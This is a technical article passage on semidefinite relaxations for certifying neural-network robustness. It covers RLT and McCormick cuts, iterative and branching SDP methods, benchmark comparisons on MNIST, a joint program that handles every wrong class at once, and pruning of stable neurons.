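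Because B-Remove succeeded, Ueda and colleagues argue that including range constraints on hidden layers is a harmful habit carried over from linear verifiers. Removing these constraints changed the optimal value only slightly on the networks they tested. But they averaged this change over problems that every method could solve, which excludes the deepest networks, and they did not report how many images each version of the program certified.

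Without these constraints, though, the 2018 program certified fewer than 10% of images on a larger network. Deleting them may therefore let the solver finish but leave the bound too loose to certify anything.

Ueda and colleagues expect a lack of strict feasibility to affect first-order methods more than interior-point solvers, though they did not test any first-order methods. SDP-FO's bound would still be valid, because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, but it could be looser. Without strict feasibility, the best multipliers may be infinitely large, so a search with a fixed number of gradient steps could stop far from the optimum.

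## Which extra constraints tighten the relaxation?

A real run of the network gives P = vvᵀ, where v is the first column of P. The semidefinite program keeps only the inequality P ⪰ vvᵀ. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) attributes the gap to the omitted inequality, P ⪯ vvᵀ. In the circle picture, this inequality would keep every vector on the vertical axis. Because it is not convex, a convex program cannot include it directly, so the methods below add weaker conditions that rule out some of the false solutions.

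### The triangle's upper edge

The triangle relaxation usually limits single neurons more tightly, but only the SDP links neurons to each other. A program with both kinds of constraint can therefore give a better bound than either relaxation alone.

For example, suppose we add a separate neuron z₃ = ReLU(x₃), with x₃ in [−5, 1], to the two-neuron example with ε = 1, whose true maximum is 2. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ + z₃ is then 3. The triangle program returns 3 + 1 = 4, and the 2018 program returns 2.41 + 1.125 ≈ 3.54. Combining their constraints gives 2.41 + 1 = 3.41, because the 2018 program is tighter on the first two neurons and the triangle program is tighter on the third.

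In the lifted program of Batten and colleagues, the upper edge adds one linear constraint per neuron and no new variables. This edge coincides with the ReLU when a neuron is stable, so it also removes the 2018 program's error on those neurons. Other valid linear inequalities can go into the SDP in the same way, including the multi-input bounds that make the two-neuron example exact.

### Multiplying two inequalities

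The triangle constrains the activations, which are in the first column of P. Most other entries stand for products, and many of these are limited only by P ⪰ 0. The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) adds further limits on these products.

The one-neuron example that returned −0.025 shows how. Its program already implies 1 − x ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0. Multiplying these gives z − xz ≥ 0, and replacing xz by its entry Y gives the cut

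Y ≤ z.

The false solution had Y = 2.25 and z = 1.125, so the cut excludes it. Since Z = Y and Z ≥ z², the cut also forces z² ≤ z. So z is at most 1, and the program returns the true margin of 0.1.

In general, if x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and z in [l_z, u_z], multiplying their limits gives four bounds on the product, the McCormick inequalities:

- P[xz] ≥ lₓP[z] + l_zP[x] − lₓl_z
- P[xz] ≤ uₓP[z] + l_zP[x] − uₓl_z
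- P[xz] ≤ lₓP[z] + u_zP[x] − lₓu_z
- P[xz] ≥ uₓP[z] + u_zP[x] − uₓu_z

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, add RLT cuts to the layerwise program of Batten and colleagues. They apply the first three inequalities above to consecutive layers. They also derive cuts on products of two activations in the same layer, for instance by multiplying the upper edge of one neuron's triangle by another neuron's activation.

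Ma and Sojoudi had earlier dismissed RLT as a waste of computing time. They proved that, for a single neuron with pre-activation a, the constraint (z − a)(z − a) ≥ 0 adds nothing to the 2018 program. The product is a squared length, and P ⪰ 0 already makes it nonnegative. But the proof doesn't cover products that involve ranges or products of two different neurons.

Lan and colleagues also leave out a useful cut, (zᵢ − aᵢ)(zⱼ − aⱼ) ≥ 0 for every pair of neurons. They argue that P ⪰ 0 already implies it, but this holds only when i = j. In the two-neuron example, the product is −0.21ε² at the solution that gives the bound of 2.41ε. Adding the cut lowers the bound to 2.31ε, whereas the cuts they use leave it unchanged.

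### Too many cuts to use them all

For layers of n and n′ neurons, there are 3nn′ cuts between the layers and 2n′(n′ − 1) within the second. Two layers of 100 neurons have 30,000 + 19,800 = 49,800 cuts. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons in the first hidden layer, there are 868,872 cuts, including those on pairs of inputs, which is far too many for an interior-point solver.

Lan and colleagues drop the cuts within layers, because they can't tell from the weights which ones matter. For the cuts between layers, they rank each neuron's inputs by the absolute value of the weight and start with the largest. This probably works because, in the ReLU constraint P[z²] = Σ wᵢP[xᵢz] + bP[z], an error in P[xᵢz] affects P[z²] in proportion to wᵢ.

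Any subset of the cuts gives a valid bound. The algorithm first adds the cuts for 10% of each neuron's inputs, and increases this to 20% only if the bound is still negative. For two layers of 100 neurons, 20% amounts to 6,000 cuts. On small random networks with two inputs and 4 to 10 hidden layers, the first 20% gave most of the improvement, and further cuts increased the running time more than they tightened the bound.

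### Raising the bound in steps

*Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023) targets the tilt of the vectors instead. In the circle picture, the margin is also a vector, the weighted sum of the activation vectors plus d**e**, where **e** is the upward unit vector and d is the bias term. This vector points straight up in a real run of the network, but the relaxation can get a low margin by letting it tilt.

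The method works as follows.

1. Solve the layerwise program and use its bound as the target t.
2. Among all feasible matrices with a margin of at least t, find the one whose margin vector is closest to t**e**. The squared distance is linear in the entries of P for a fixed t, so this is another semidefinite program of about the same size.
3. Raise t by the distance found, and repeat until t is positive or the distance is zero.

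The new target, t + r, is a valid lower bound on the margin, where r is the smallest distance from t**e** over all feasible matrices. A real run with margin m has the margin vector m**e**, whose distance from t**e** is m − t. This distance is at least r, so m ≥ t + r. The published algorithm also penalises errors on stable active neurons in each layer, but these errors are zero in a real run, so the argument still holds.

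Lan and colleagues prove that the bounds never decrease and that they converge to the optimum of a tighter, nonconvex program. They do not prove a limit on the number of steps.

### Results on the MNIST benchmarks

The table combines the 2022 and 2023 papers' results on three fully connected networks. The name 6×100 means five hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the other names follow the same pattern. Each cell gives the percentage of images certified, with the average seconds per image in brackets where available. The SDP figures are for the first 100 test images.

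Where a 2022 cell has two percentages, the first was computed with pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic and the second with tighter symbolic bounds, which come from passing linear expressions through the network. The 2022 times are estimates from five images, using interval arithmetic bounds.

| | 6×100 (2022) | 9×100 (2022) | 6×100 (2023) | 9×100 (2023) | 6×200 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
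| Attack limit | 91 | 86 | 91 | 86 | 96 |
| Linear program | 21 | 18 | 0 (2.8) | 1 (4.4) | 3 (6.3) |
| OptC2V | 42.9 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| PRIMA | 51.0 | 42.8 | 51 | 42.8 | 69 |
| β-CROWN | 69.9 | 62.0 | 78 (238) | 69 (461) | 84 (190) |
| 2018 program | – (6,760) | – (11,899) | 52 (6,760) | 22 (2,148) | 76 (25,850) |
| Layerwise SDP | 60 / 75 (1,900) | 22 / 35 (7,119) | 75 (1,414) | 35 (446) | 92 (3,180) |
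| Layerwise SDP with RLT | 82 / 90 (3,297) | 56 / 70 (10,800) | – | – | – |
| Iterative SDP | – | – | 83 (3,749) | 47 (625) | 94 (5,597) |

OptC2V is the method from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. PRIMA uses linear constraints on several neurons at once, and β-CROWN adds neuron splitting to linear bound propagation. SDP-FO, the first-order method of Dathathri and colleagues, certified no images on any of these networks.

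The radius ε is 0.026 for 6×100 and 0.015 for 6×200. For 9×100, the 2022 paper gives 0.015 and the 2023 paper gives 0.026. Both papers report the same attack limit and the same layerwise result with tighter bounds, so one of the two radii is probably a misprint.

With symbolic bounds, the RLT cuts raised the certified share by 15 points on the 6×100 network and 35 points on the 9×100 network. Replacing interval arithmetic with symbolic bounds raised the certified share of the plain layerwise relaxation by 15 and 13 points, respectively, so better pre-activation bounds can help as much as new constraints.

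The 2023 paper describes its method as provably tighter than the 2022 one. That is true only if the iterative program also includes the RLT cuts, and the paper's table doesn't include such a version. The tested version certified 83% and 47% on the two shared networks, compared with 90% and 70% for RLT.

The advantage over linear methods depends on which β-CROWN figures we use. RLT is ahead by 20 and 8 points against the figures that the 2022 paper took from the literature. β-CROWN did better in the 2023 rerun, where its 69% on 9×100 is one point below RLT. β-CROWN needed under eight minutes per image, while RLT took about three hours with the looser bounds, but these times are only a rough guide because the computers differed. On 6×200, the iterative SDP certified 10 points more than β-CROWN but took 29 times as long.

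Lan and colleagues also report an improvement from 0%, for a linear program with interval bounds, to 82% on a network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. But the same table lists 80% for interval arithmetic alone, a figure taken from another paper. Such a linear program is at least as tight as interval arithmetic, so the 0% and the 80% can't both describe the same test. The 2-point gain over interval arithmetic is therefore a safer estimate than the 82-point gain over the linear program.

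### Forbidding negative products

The cut missing from the 2022 paper belongs to a larger family. In the exact program of Brown and colleagues, each neuron has a positive part λ⁺ = z and a negative part λ⁻ = z − a. For a = 3 the parts are 3 and 0, and for a = −2 they are 0 and 2. The program also splits each input into two nonnegative parts and gives each inequality a slack variable, such as s = ε + x₂ for the limit x₂ ≥ −ε.

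Every variable is now nonnegative, so every product of two variables must be nonnegative. The exact program requires the lifted matrix to be completely positive, meaning that it has the form BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. Even deciding whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

The doubly non-negative relaxation replaces this requirement with two easier ones, that the matrix be positive semidefinite and that none of its entries be negative. In effect, it includes an RLT cut for every pair of variables. In the two-neuron example, one of these cuts is (ε + x₂)(z₁ − a₁) ≥ 0. This cut and its mirror image, (ε − x₂)(z₂ − a₂) ≥ 0, together lower the SDP bound from 2.41ε to 2.16ε.

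Zhang and colleagues report that in Brown and colleagues' ablation experiments, leaving out the entrywise nonnegativity condition produced relative errors of 10² to 10⁴. The condition therefore accounts for much of the tightness of this formulation, which uses nonnegativity as part of its definition of a ReLU.

The tighter relaxation needs a much larger matrix. For a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the standard P has 885 rows. Adding the split variables and a slack for each side of the input box increases this to about 3,300 rows, and each of the roughly 5.6 million distinct entries needs a sign constraint.

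The low-rank method of Zhang and colleagues avoids storing this matrix. Its 95% match with the exact optimum is the best evidence that the doubly non-negative relaxation is tight in practice, but it is weak evidence for large trained classifiers because the test needed a mixed-integer solver to find the exact optimum. Some runs also stopped at local optima, which the method's optimality check identified.

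### Chords and splitting

Another family of methods directly approximates the missing condition P ⪯ vvᵀ. For a chosen weighted sum of the inputs and activations, let t be its value computed from the first column of P, and let s be the combination of entries in P that represents its square. The relaxation guarantees s ≥ t², and the missing condition would add s ≤ t².

The points under a parabola do not form a convex set, but if t lies between l and u, the chord gives a valid linear limit:

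s ≤ (l + u)t − lu.

The range constraint on each activation is already a chord of this kind. Adding chords for other weighted sums or shortening the intervals tightens the relaxation.

Ma and Sojoudi add chords one round at a time and sharpen them with disjunctive programming, which splits an interval into cases and looks for linear inequalities that hold in every case. The bound never gets worse from one round to the next, and they report that the gap shrinks towards zero as they add cuts. But each round requires solving the full, undecomposed semidefinite program plus a linear program, which Lan and colleagues consider too slow for large networks.

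Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023) need far fewer weighted sums in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*. They represent the quadratic part of each product constraint, z² − Σ wᵢxᵢz − bz = 0, by a symmetric matrix and prove that this matrix has at most one negative eigenvalue. Only the direction of that eigenvalue can cause the relaxation error. If s = t² held for this one direction per neuron, the program would be exact.

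For a neuron with one input and weight 1, the direction is x + 0.41z. In the false solution of the one-neuron example, the vector for this sum tilts away from the axis, which is how the positive and negative errors cancel.

Since s = t² is not convex, Lan and colleagues use the chord and then apply branch-and-bound. Halving the interval for t cuts the chord's largest possible error to a quarter. They show that the method can in principle close the gap completely, but each split requires solving a new set of semidefinite programs, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

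*Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2024) splits the input region instead. In the two-neuron example, dividing the range of x₂ at zero gives two mirror-image halves. The linear bound falls from 3ε to 2.67ε, and the SDP bound from 2.41ε to about 2.19ε. One split therefore removes about half of the SDP's error, but it requires solving two programs, which are independent and can run in parallel.

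For the triangle relaxation, Anderson and colleagues prove that a finite partition designed around the ReLUs removes the error. This partition may be too large to use, and finding the single neuron whose split reduces the error most is NP-hard, so they choose splits that minimise a worst-case estimate of the error.

Their guarantee for the SDP is weaker. For one hidden layer, they measure how far the solution is from rank one, and prove that splitting along a given input coordinate minimises this measure when the pieces are equal in size. They also derive which coordinate to split, again from a worst-case estimate. They give no such optimality results for deep networks, but in their experiments SDP branching certified more inputs than linear branching.

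### Proofs with polynomials of higher degree

The one-neuron proof by the S-procedure used the square of a linear expression and constant multipliers. Sum-of-squares relaxations of order 2 also allow squares of quadratic expressions, and the multiplier of an inequality can be a sum of squares.

Each order is again a semidefinite program, and for a bounded input region the bounds converge to the exact value as the order rises. But the matrix has one row for every monomial of degree up to the chosen order. With 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, it has 985 rows at order 1 and 485,605 at order 2. Even with only 20 variables, it grows from 21 rows at order 1 to 231 at order 2.

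Sparse versions use smaller matrices for groups of variables that interact. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove that such a version is exact at order 2 for some networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. In addition to a condition on the objective, their theorem requires three things:

- Each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron.
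- If two neurons share inputs, the shared part enters both through the same weighted sum, up to a factor.
- Each of these neurons also has private inputs with enough influence to make it active or inactive, whatever the shared inputs are.

The result is useful as theory because it handles an interaction between two neurons, whereas Azuma and colleagues could previously treat only neurons that share no inputs. But an ordinary fully connected layer violates the conditions as soon as two neurons are unstable, because every neuron uses every input and so none has private inputs. The two-neuron example fails for the same reason, and its neurons also depend on two different combinations of the shared inputs.

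## How can one program cover every wrong class?

The semidefinite verifiers of Raghunathan, Batten, Lan and their colleagues all use targeted programs, so certifying an image with K possible classes takes K − 1 solves. That is 9 solves for MNIST, 99 for CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs) and 999 for ImageNet-1k.

The programs for one image have the same constraints and differ only in their objective. This saves an interior-point solver little work, because it rebuilds its linear system from the current P at every step, and the successive values of P are different for each objective. Running the programs in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total computation.

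The definition of robustness doesn't require separate programs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes verification as a double minimum,

min over inputs x of min over wrong classes j of (s_y(x) − sⱼ(x)),

where sⱼ is the score of class j and y is the correct class. Fixing the class first gives the targeted programs. The joint program of Boyer and colleagues instead lets the solver choose the input and the class together. Other kinds of verifier had found ways around the repetition before.

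### Ordering the classes and stopping early

*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) keeps a separate problem for each wrong class but starts with the class that looks most likely to overtake the correct one. The method bounds every class score over the allowed inputs and ranks each wrong class by its upper bound minus the correct class's lower bound. If the difference is negative, that class cannot overtake the correct one, and the verifier skips it. The search ends at the first counterexample.

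The list depends on the radius. For one image of a 7, the list was empty at radius 3, so the image was certified without solving any program. At radius 5, the list contained the digits 3, 9 and 2, in that order. At radius 7, it contained seven digits, with 9 now first.

Guo and colleagues report speedups of up to 218 times, but most of the largest gains come from skipping classes. One of the four verifiers they modified already skipped impossible classes, so its speedup came from the ordering alone and was at most 4.55 times. The benefit also shrinks as the radius grows. On their smallest network, another verifier ran about 13 times as fast at the smallest radius and no faster at nine times that radius.

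A semidefinite verifier can use the same idea but stop at the first negative bound. A negative bound means that the program cannot certify the image, even though it is not a counterexample, so the verifier can skip the remaining margins. This saves time only on images that the verifier fails to certify, because a certified image needs a positive bound for every class on the list.

### Making the choice of class part of the network

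Another approach adds layers that compute the smallest margin. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) uses max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, to turn a property with many conditions into a single number. The verifier then only has to check whether that number can be negative.

ReLUs can also compute the highest wrong score, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) applies this formula to pairs of scores in rounds, as in a knockout tournament. Finding the highest of 9 wrong scores takes 8 comparisons in 4 rounds, and finding the highest of 999 takes 998 in 10 rounds.

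This would give the 2018 semidefinite program a single output without changing its constraints. But each round of comparisons adds a layer, and most of the new ReLUs would be unstable because either score in a comparison may be the higher one. The relaxation already tends to get looser with depth, so this is an unattractive way to reduce the number of solves. Bunel and colleagues claim that their conversion lets one procedure handle complex properties, but they don't claim that it makes the problem easier.

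Mixed-integer solvers can represent the maximum directly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* introduces a variable t for the highest wrong score and a binary variable aⱼ for each wrong class:

- t ≥ sⱼ
- t ≤ sⱼ + (1 − aⱼ)(U₋ⱼ − Lⱼ)
- Σ aⱼ = 1

Here Lⱼ and Uⱼ are proven lower and upper bounds on sⱼ, and U₋ⱼ is the largest upper bound among the other wrong classes. If aⱼ is 1, the first two lines force t to equal sⱼ. If aⱼ is 0, the upper limit that the second line puts on t is at least U₋ⱼ, so that line has no effect. The solver looks for an allowed input with s_y < t. One search covers all the wrong classes, but the solver may have to branch on the binary variables.

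### Why linear bound propagation hardly notices the problem

In linear bound propagation, each extra class only adds a row to the matrices of the backward pass. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a verifier that does this by appending the matrix of output constraints to the network as a final layer, which needs no relaxation because it is linear.

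The pre-activation bounds on hidden neurons don't depend on the target class, so all the margins can use the same bounds. LeCates and Wu compute them with a similar backward pass that has one row for each hidden neuron. The final pass for 999 margins therefore has as many rows as a pass that bounds a hidden layer of 999 neurons.

Each backward bound pass is also fast, taking about as long as an ordinary gradient computation, and many can run as a batch, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier. Extra classes still add some computation, since different margins may need different slopes α and the hard ones may need splitting. But the repetition is mainly a problem for methods that call a solver for each class.

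### A quadratic model that selects the class

Boyer and colleagues add one variable βⱼ for each wrong class to the quadratic model of the network. Their joint model is

minimise s_y − Σ βⱼsⱼ subject to

- the constraints that describe the network and the allowed inputs
- Σ βⱼ = 1
- βⱼ² = βⱼ for every wrong class j

with both sums over the wrong classes. The last constraint allows only the values 0 and 1. Since the βⱼ add up to one, exactly one of them is 1, and the objective is the margin against that class.

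The optimum of this model equals the smallest of the K − 1 targeted optima. To prove this, let m*ⱼ be the worst-case margin against class j.

1. Take an input where the margin against j is m*ⱼ and set βⱼ = 1. This point is feasible in the joint model and has objective m*ⱼ. So the joint optimum is at most m*ⱼ for every j.
2. Any feasible point of the joint model selects some class j, and its objective is the margin against j at an allowed input. That margin is at least m*ⱼ, so the joint optimum can't be below the smallest of these values.

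The two-neuron network from the first section can serve as an example if we add a third class. Its activations are z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The correct score is z₁ + 2.4. Let wrong class A have the original wrong score, z₂, and let the new wrong class B have score z₁ + 1. The worst-case margin is 0.4 against A and 1.4 against B. The joint model minimises

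z₁ + 2.4 − β_A z₂ − β_B(z₁ + 1),

and its optimum is 0.4, with β_A = 1.

The optimum would be the same if β could take fractional values. At a fixed input, Σ βⱼsⱼ is then a weighted average of the wrong scores, which is largest when all the weight is on the highest score. The constraint βⱼ² = βⱼ is still useful because it limits the entries of P after the relaxation.

A positive bound from the joint program certifies the image against every wrong class. A negative bound doesn't show which classes caused the failure, whereas targeted programs give a separate result for each class. Sometimes only certain mistakes matter. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which can safely mistake a dog for a cat but not for a car. The joint program can handle this case if we include βⱼ only for the harmful classes.

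### Leaving out classes that can't have the highest wrong score

Suppose the upper bound Uⱼ on the score of one wrong class j is below the lower bound Lᵢ on the score of another wrong class i. Then sᵢ exceeds sⱼ at every allowed input, so the margin against i is smaller than the margin against j. Class j therefore never attains the joint minimum, so Boyer and colleagues drop it from the model.

In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [0, 3], so B's score lies in [1, 4]. If we add a class C with score ½z₂ − 1, its score lies in [−1, 0.5]. Since 0.5 is below 1, C's score is always lower than B's, and we can leave β_C out of the program.

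After C is dropped, it remains unproven that C is harmless until the program certifies the image against B. That result also covers C, because the margin against C is larger than the margin against B. Guo and colleagues' test instead compares each wrong class with the correct one, and can certify a class outright. Comparing wrong classes with each other can exclude a class even when its range overlaps the correct class's range.

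Both tests miss some dominated classes because they compare ranges. If C's score were ½z₂ − 0.2, its range would be [−0.2, 1.3], which overlaps the ranges of A and B. But A's score minus C's would be ½z₂ + 0.2, which is always positive. Linear bound propagation can bound this difference directly, but this adds one row for each pair of classes it compares.

The exclusion rule is older than the joint program. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* used it to simplify the maximum and counted how many labels it eliminated on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. These counts include comparisons with the correct class. How much the rule helps depends heavily on the network. It eliminated an average of 6.87 labels for a convolutional network trained with a linear relaxation, 3.14 for an adversarially trained one, and zero for a network with one hidden layer trained with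 a semidefinite bound.

### Extending the last matrix

To relax the joint model, Boyer and colleagues start from the layerwise decomposition, which has one lifted matrix for each pair of consecutive layers. The class scores depend directly only on the last hidden layer, so only the last matrix needs to grow. With z⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾ and z⁽ᴴ⁾ as the last two hidden layers, it now represents the pairwise products of the entries of

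(1, z⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾, z⁽ᴴ⁾, β).

Write z for z⁽ᴴ⁾, and let wⱼ and bⱼ be the output weights and bias of class j, so that sⱼ = wⱼ·z + bⱼ. The product of βⱼ and a score is then a linear combination of entries of P:

P[βⱼsᵢ] = wᵢ·P[βⱼz] + bᵢP[βⱼ].

The relaxed objective is s_y − Σ P[βⱼsⱼ], or written out,

w_y·P[z] + b_y − Σ (wⱼ·P[βⱼz] + bⱼP[βⱼ]).

The preprint omits P[βⱼ] from the last term and prints only bⱼ. The formula as printed would subtract the biases of all wrong classes instead of only the selected class's bias. In the example, selecting A would give a margin that is too low by 1, the bias of B.

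The conditions on β become

- Σ P[βⱼ] = 1
- P[βⱼ²] = P[βⱼ] for each wrong class j
- P[βᵢβⱼ] = 0 for i ≠ j, because two classes can't both be selected.

These conditions allow fractional values such as β_A = β_B = ½, which don't by themselves make the bound too low. Suppose P is the average of several matrices from real runs of the network, each with its own selected class. Then P[βⱼ] is the share of runs that select class j, and P[βⱼz] is this share times the average activations in those runs. The objective is the average of the runs' margins, so it can't be below the smallest margin. The bound is too low only when the minimising P is not such an average.

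In the circle picture, where **e** is the upward unit vector, let **b**ⱼ be the vector for βⱼ. Its height and its squared length are both equal to P[βⱼ], and the vectors for different classes are perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared length of their sum is Σ P[βⱼ] = 1. The height of the sum is also 1, so the sum must be **e** itself. Taking the inner product with any activation vector gives

P[z] = Σ P[βⱼz].

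The activations therefore split into one part for each class, and the program doesn't need a separate constraint to ensure this.

The same fact causes trouble for interior-point solvers. Since **e** is the sum of the vectors **b**ⱼ, the matrix always has a zero eigenvalue, so the program has no strictly feasible point at any depth. We can fix this by removing one class's row from the matrix and replacing its β everywhere with 1 minus the sum of the others. This loses no information and makes the matrix slightly smaller.

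### Linking β to the scores

Positive semidefiniteness alone leaves a lot of freedom in the products P[βⱼsᵢ]. The McCormick inequalities limit them further. For β in [0, 1] and a score s in [L, U], they are:

| Product of limits | Resulting inequality |
|---|---|
| β(s − L) ≥ 0 | βs ≥ Lβ |
| β(U − s) ≥ 0 | βs ≤ Uβ |
| (1 − β)(s − L) ≥ 0 | βs ≤ s − L(1 − β) |
| (1 − β)(U − s) ≥ 0 | βs ≥ s − U(1 − β) |

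In the program, the variable P[βs] replaces the product βs. The first two inequalities force P[βs] to be 0 when β is 0, and the last two force it to equal s when β is 1. When β is fractional, the inequalities allow an interval of values. For example, if s ranges over [0, 3], then at β = ½ and s = 2, P[βs] can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

The preprint prints the last inequality with the wrong sign, as βs ≥ s − U(β − 1). For β = 0, s = 1 and U = 3, this would require 0 ≥ 4. A program with that constraint would exclude real runs of the network, so its minimum could be too high and it could certify an unsafe image. This error and the one in the objective both look like misprints, and neither shows that the code behind the experiments is wrong.

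### Two cuts for each pair of classes

Boyer and colleagues also introduce two constraints that link the variables of two different wrong classes, i and j. After some rearrangement, the first is

βⱼ(Uⱼ − sⱼ) + (1 − βᵢ − βⱼ)(sᵢ − Lᵢ) ≥ 0,

and the second is

βⱼsⱼ ≥ sᵢ − (1 − βⱼ)Uᵢ.

We can check both by putting in the possible values of β:

| Selected class | First cut | Second cut |
|---|---|---|
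| i | 0 ≥ 0 | sᵢ ≤ Uᵢ |
| j | sⱼ ≤ Uⱼ | sⱼ ≥ sᵢ |
| another class | sᵢ ≥ Lᵢ | sᵢ ≤ Uᵢ |

Every condition for the first cut holds at every allowed input, so the cut is valid in the ordinary sense, but it may be redundant. Because P[z] = Σ P[βⱼz], the cut's second term equals the sum of βₖ(sᵢ − Lᵢ) over all wrong classes k other than i and j. The McCormick inequalities already make each of these products nonnegative, as well as βⱼ(Uⱼ − sⱼ). So if the program includes these inequalities for every pair of a β and a score, the first cut adds nothing. The printed inequalities have two separate class indices, which suggests that the program includes them all.

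The second cut differs because its condition, sⱼ ≥ sᵢ, can remove feasible points. The joint model lets us select any wrong class at any input, even a class with a low score. In the example, the input (1, 1) gives z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so the scores are 4.4 for the correct class, 0 for A and 3 for B. Selecting A is feasible and gives a margin of 4.4, but the cut requires 0 ≥ 3, so it removes this point.

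Boyer and colleagues call both cuts valid inequalities of the joint model. That term usually means that every feasible point satisfies them. Some feasible points violate the second cut, but no optimal point does. If a wrong class i had a higher score than the selected class j, switching to i would lower the objective. At an optimal point, the selected class therefore has the highest score of any wrong class, so the point satisfies the cut for every other wrong class.

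The cut can therefore remove feasible points, but it preserves the optimum. This is enough for certification because the lifted matrix of an optimal run is still feasible in the relaxation, so the relaxed minimum stays at or below the true one. The mixed-integer model includes the same condition, since t must be at least as large as every wrong score.

A simpler version of the second cut is stronger:

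P[βⱼsⱼ] ≥ P[βⱼsᵢ].

This is the lifted form of βⱼ(sⱼ − sᵢ) ≥ 0. If j is selected, the constraint requires sⱼ ≥ sᵢ, and otherwise both sides are zero. The last McCormick inequality gives P[βⱼsᵢ] ≥ sᵢ − (1 − βⱼ)Uᵢ, so the simpler version implies the printed one. The simpler version needs no bounds on the scores and no new entries of P.

The targeted program for class j could also include sⱼ ≥ sᵢ for every other wrong class i, so that it covers only the inputs where j scores highest among the wrong classes. Together, the K − 1 programs would still cover every allowed input.

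### How the program grows with the number of classes

The joint program replaces K − 1 solves with one, but that solve has more matrix rows and many more constraints. The table shows how many of each it adds when the last two hidden layers have 100 neurons each, no class is excluded, and the program includes every pairwise constraint. Without β, the last matrix has 201 rows.

| | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
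|---|---|---|---|
| Rows added | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Rows in the last matrix | 210 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Equations P[βᵢβⱼ] = 0 | 36 | 4,851 | 498,501 |
| McCormick inequalities, every β with every score | 324 | 39,204 | 3,992,004 |
| Pairwise cuts, two for each ordered pair | 144 | 19,404 | 1,994,004 |

The number of rows grows in proportion to the number of classes, and the number of pairwise constraints grows with the square of the number of classes. If the time for matrix computations grows with the cube of the matrix's side length, the β rows multiply the work on the last matrix by 1.14 for 10 classes, 3.3 for 100 classes and 213 for 1,000 classes. These factors are well below the 9, 99 and 999 solves that the joint program replaces.

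The constraints are the greater obstacle. For 1,000 classes, the equations P[βᵢβⱼ] = 0 alone would give an interior-point solver a system of nearly half a million equations, which would take about two terabytes to store as a dense matrix. For 100 classes, all the pairwise constraints in the table would take about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a large server. RLT cuts between the hidden layers would need additional memory.

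A program for 1,000 classes would therefore have to leave out most of these constraints. The bound remains valid with any subset of them, and some cheaper substitutes keep part of their effect:

- The objective uses only the products of each βⱼ with its own score. Restricting the McCormick inequalities to these leaves 3,996 of them.
- Adding up the simpler version of the second cut over all j gives Σ P[βⱼsⱼ] ≥ sᵢ, which is the mixed-integer condition t ≥ sᵢ. This takes 999 constraints instead of 997,002, but it is weaker.
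- A single equation can require the products P[βᵢβⱼ] with i ≠ j to add up to zero. The vectors **b**ⱼ still add up to **e**, but positive and negative products can now cancel.

When the score bounds are tight enough, excluding dominated classes helps more than any of these substitutes, because it removes both rows and pairs without loosening the model. If it removed 900 of the 999 wrong classes, the program would be no larger than the one for 100 classes.

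## Which neurons can be removed from the program, and at what price?

Excluding dominated classes shrinks only the last matrix of the joint program. To shrink the others, we have to remove neurons, which is possible if they are stable over the allowed inputs. Removing a stable inactive neuron does not loosen the bound, but removing a stable active one can, because it creates products that the layerwise matrices do not contain.

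### Inactive neurons

The output z of a stable inactive neuron is always 0, and so is every product of z with another variable. We can therefore delete the neuron's row and column from P, together with all its constraints, without changing the exact problem.

Deleting the neuron does not loosen the relaxation either. If the program limits z to the range [0, 0], the neuron's row in P contains only zeros, and deletion removes only those zeros. Without this limit, z may rise above 0, and deletion makes the bound tighter.

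Deletion also helps the solver, because a zero on the diagonal rules out strict feasibility. Facial reduction is a general technique for replacing a program that lacks strict feasibility with a smaller equivalent one. It usually requires solving further semidefinite programs to find what to remove, and Ueda and colleagues considered it impractical for neural networks. A neuron known to be inactive can be removed without this search.

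### Finding the stable neurons

A verifier may remove a neuron only if it has proved that the neuron is stable. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, point out that deciding exactly whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. If we attach one more ReLU to a network's output, whether that ReLU is stable depends on the sign of the output, and determining that sign is the original verification problem.

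Verifiers therefore rely on approximate bounds. Ueda and colleagues use α-CROWN, and Zhong and colleagues use the faster CROWN. These bounds never label an unstable neuron as stable, but they can miss stable neurons. A missed neuron takes up a row of the matrix, but the certificate remains valid.

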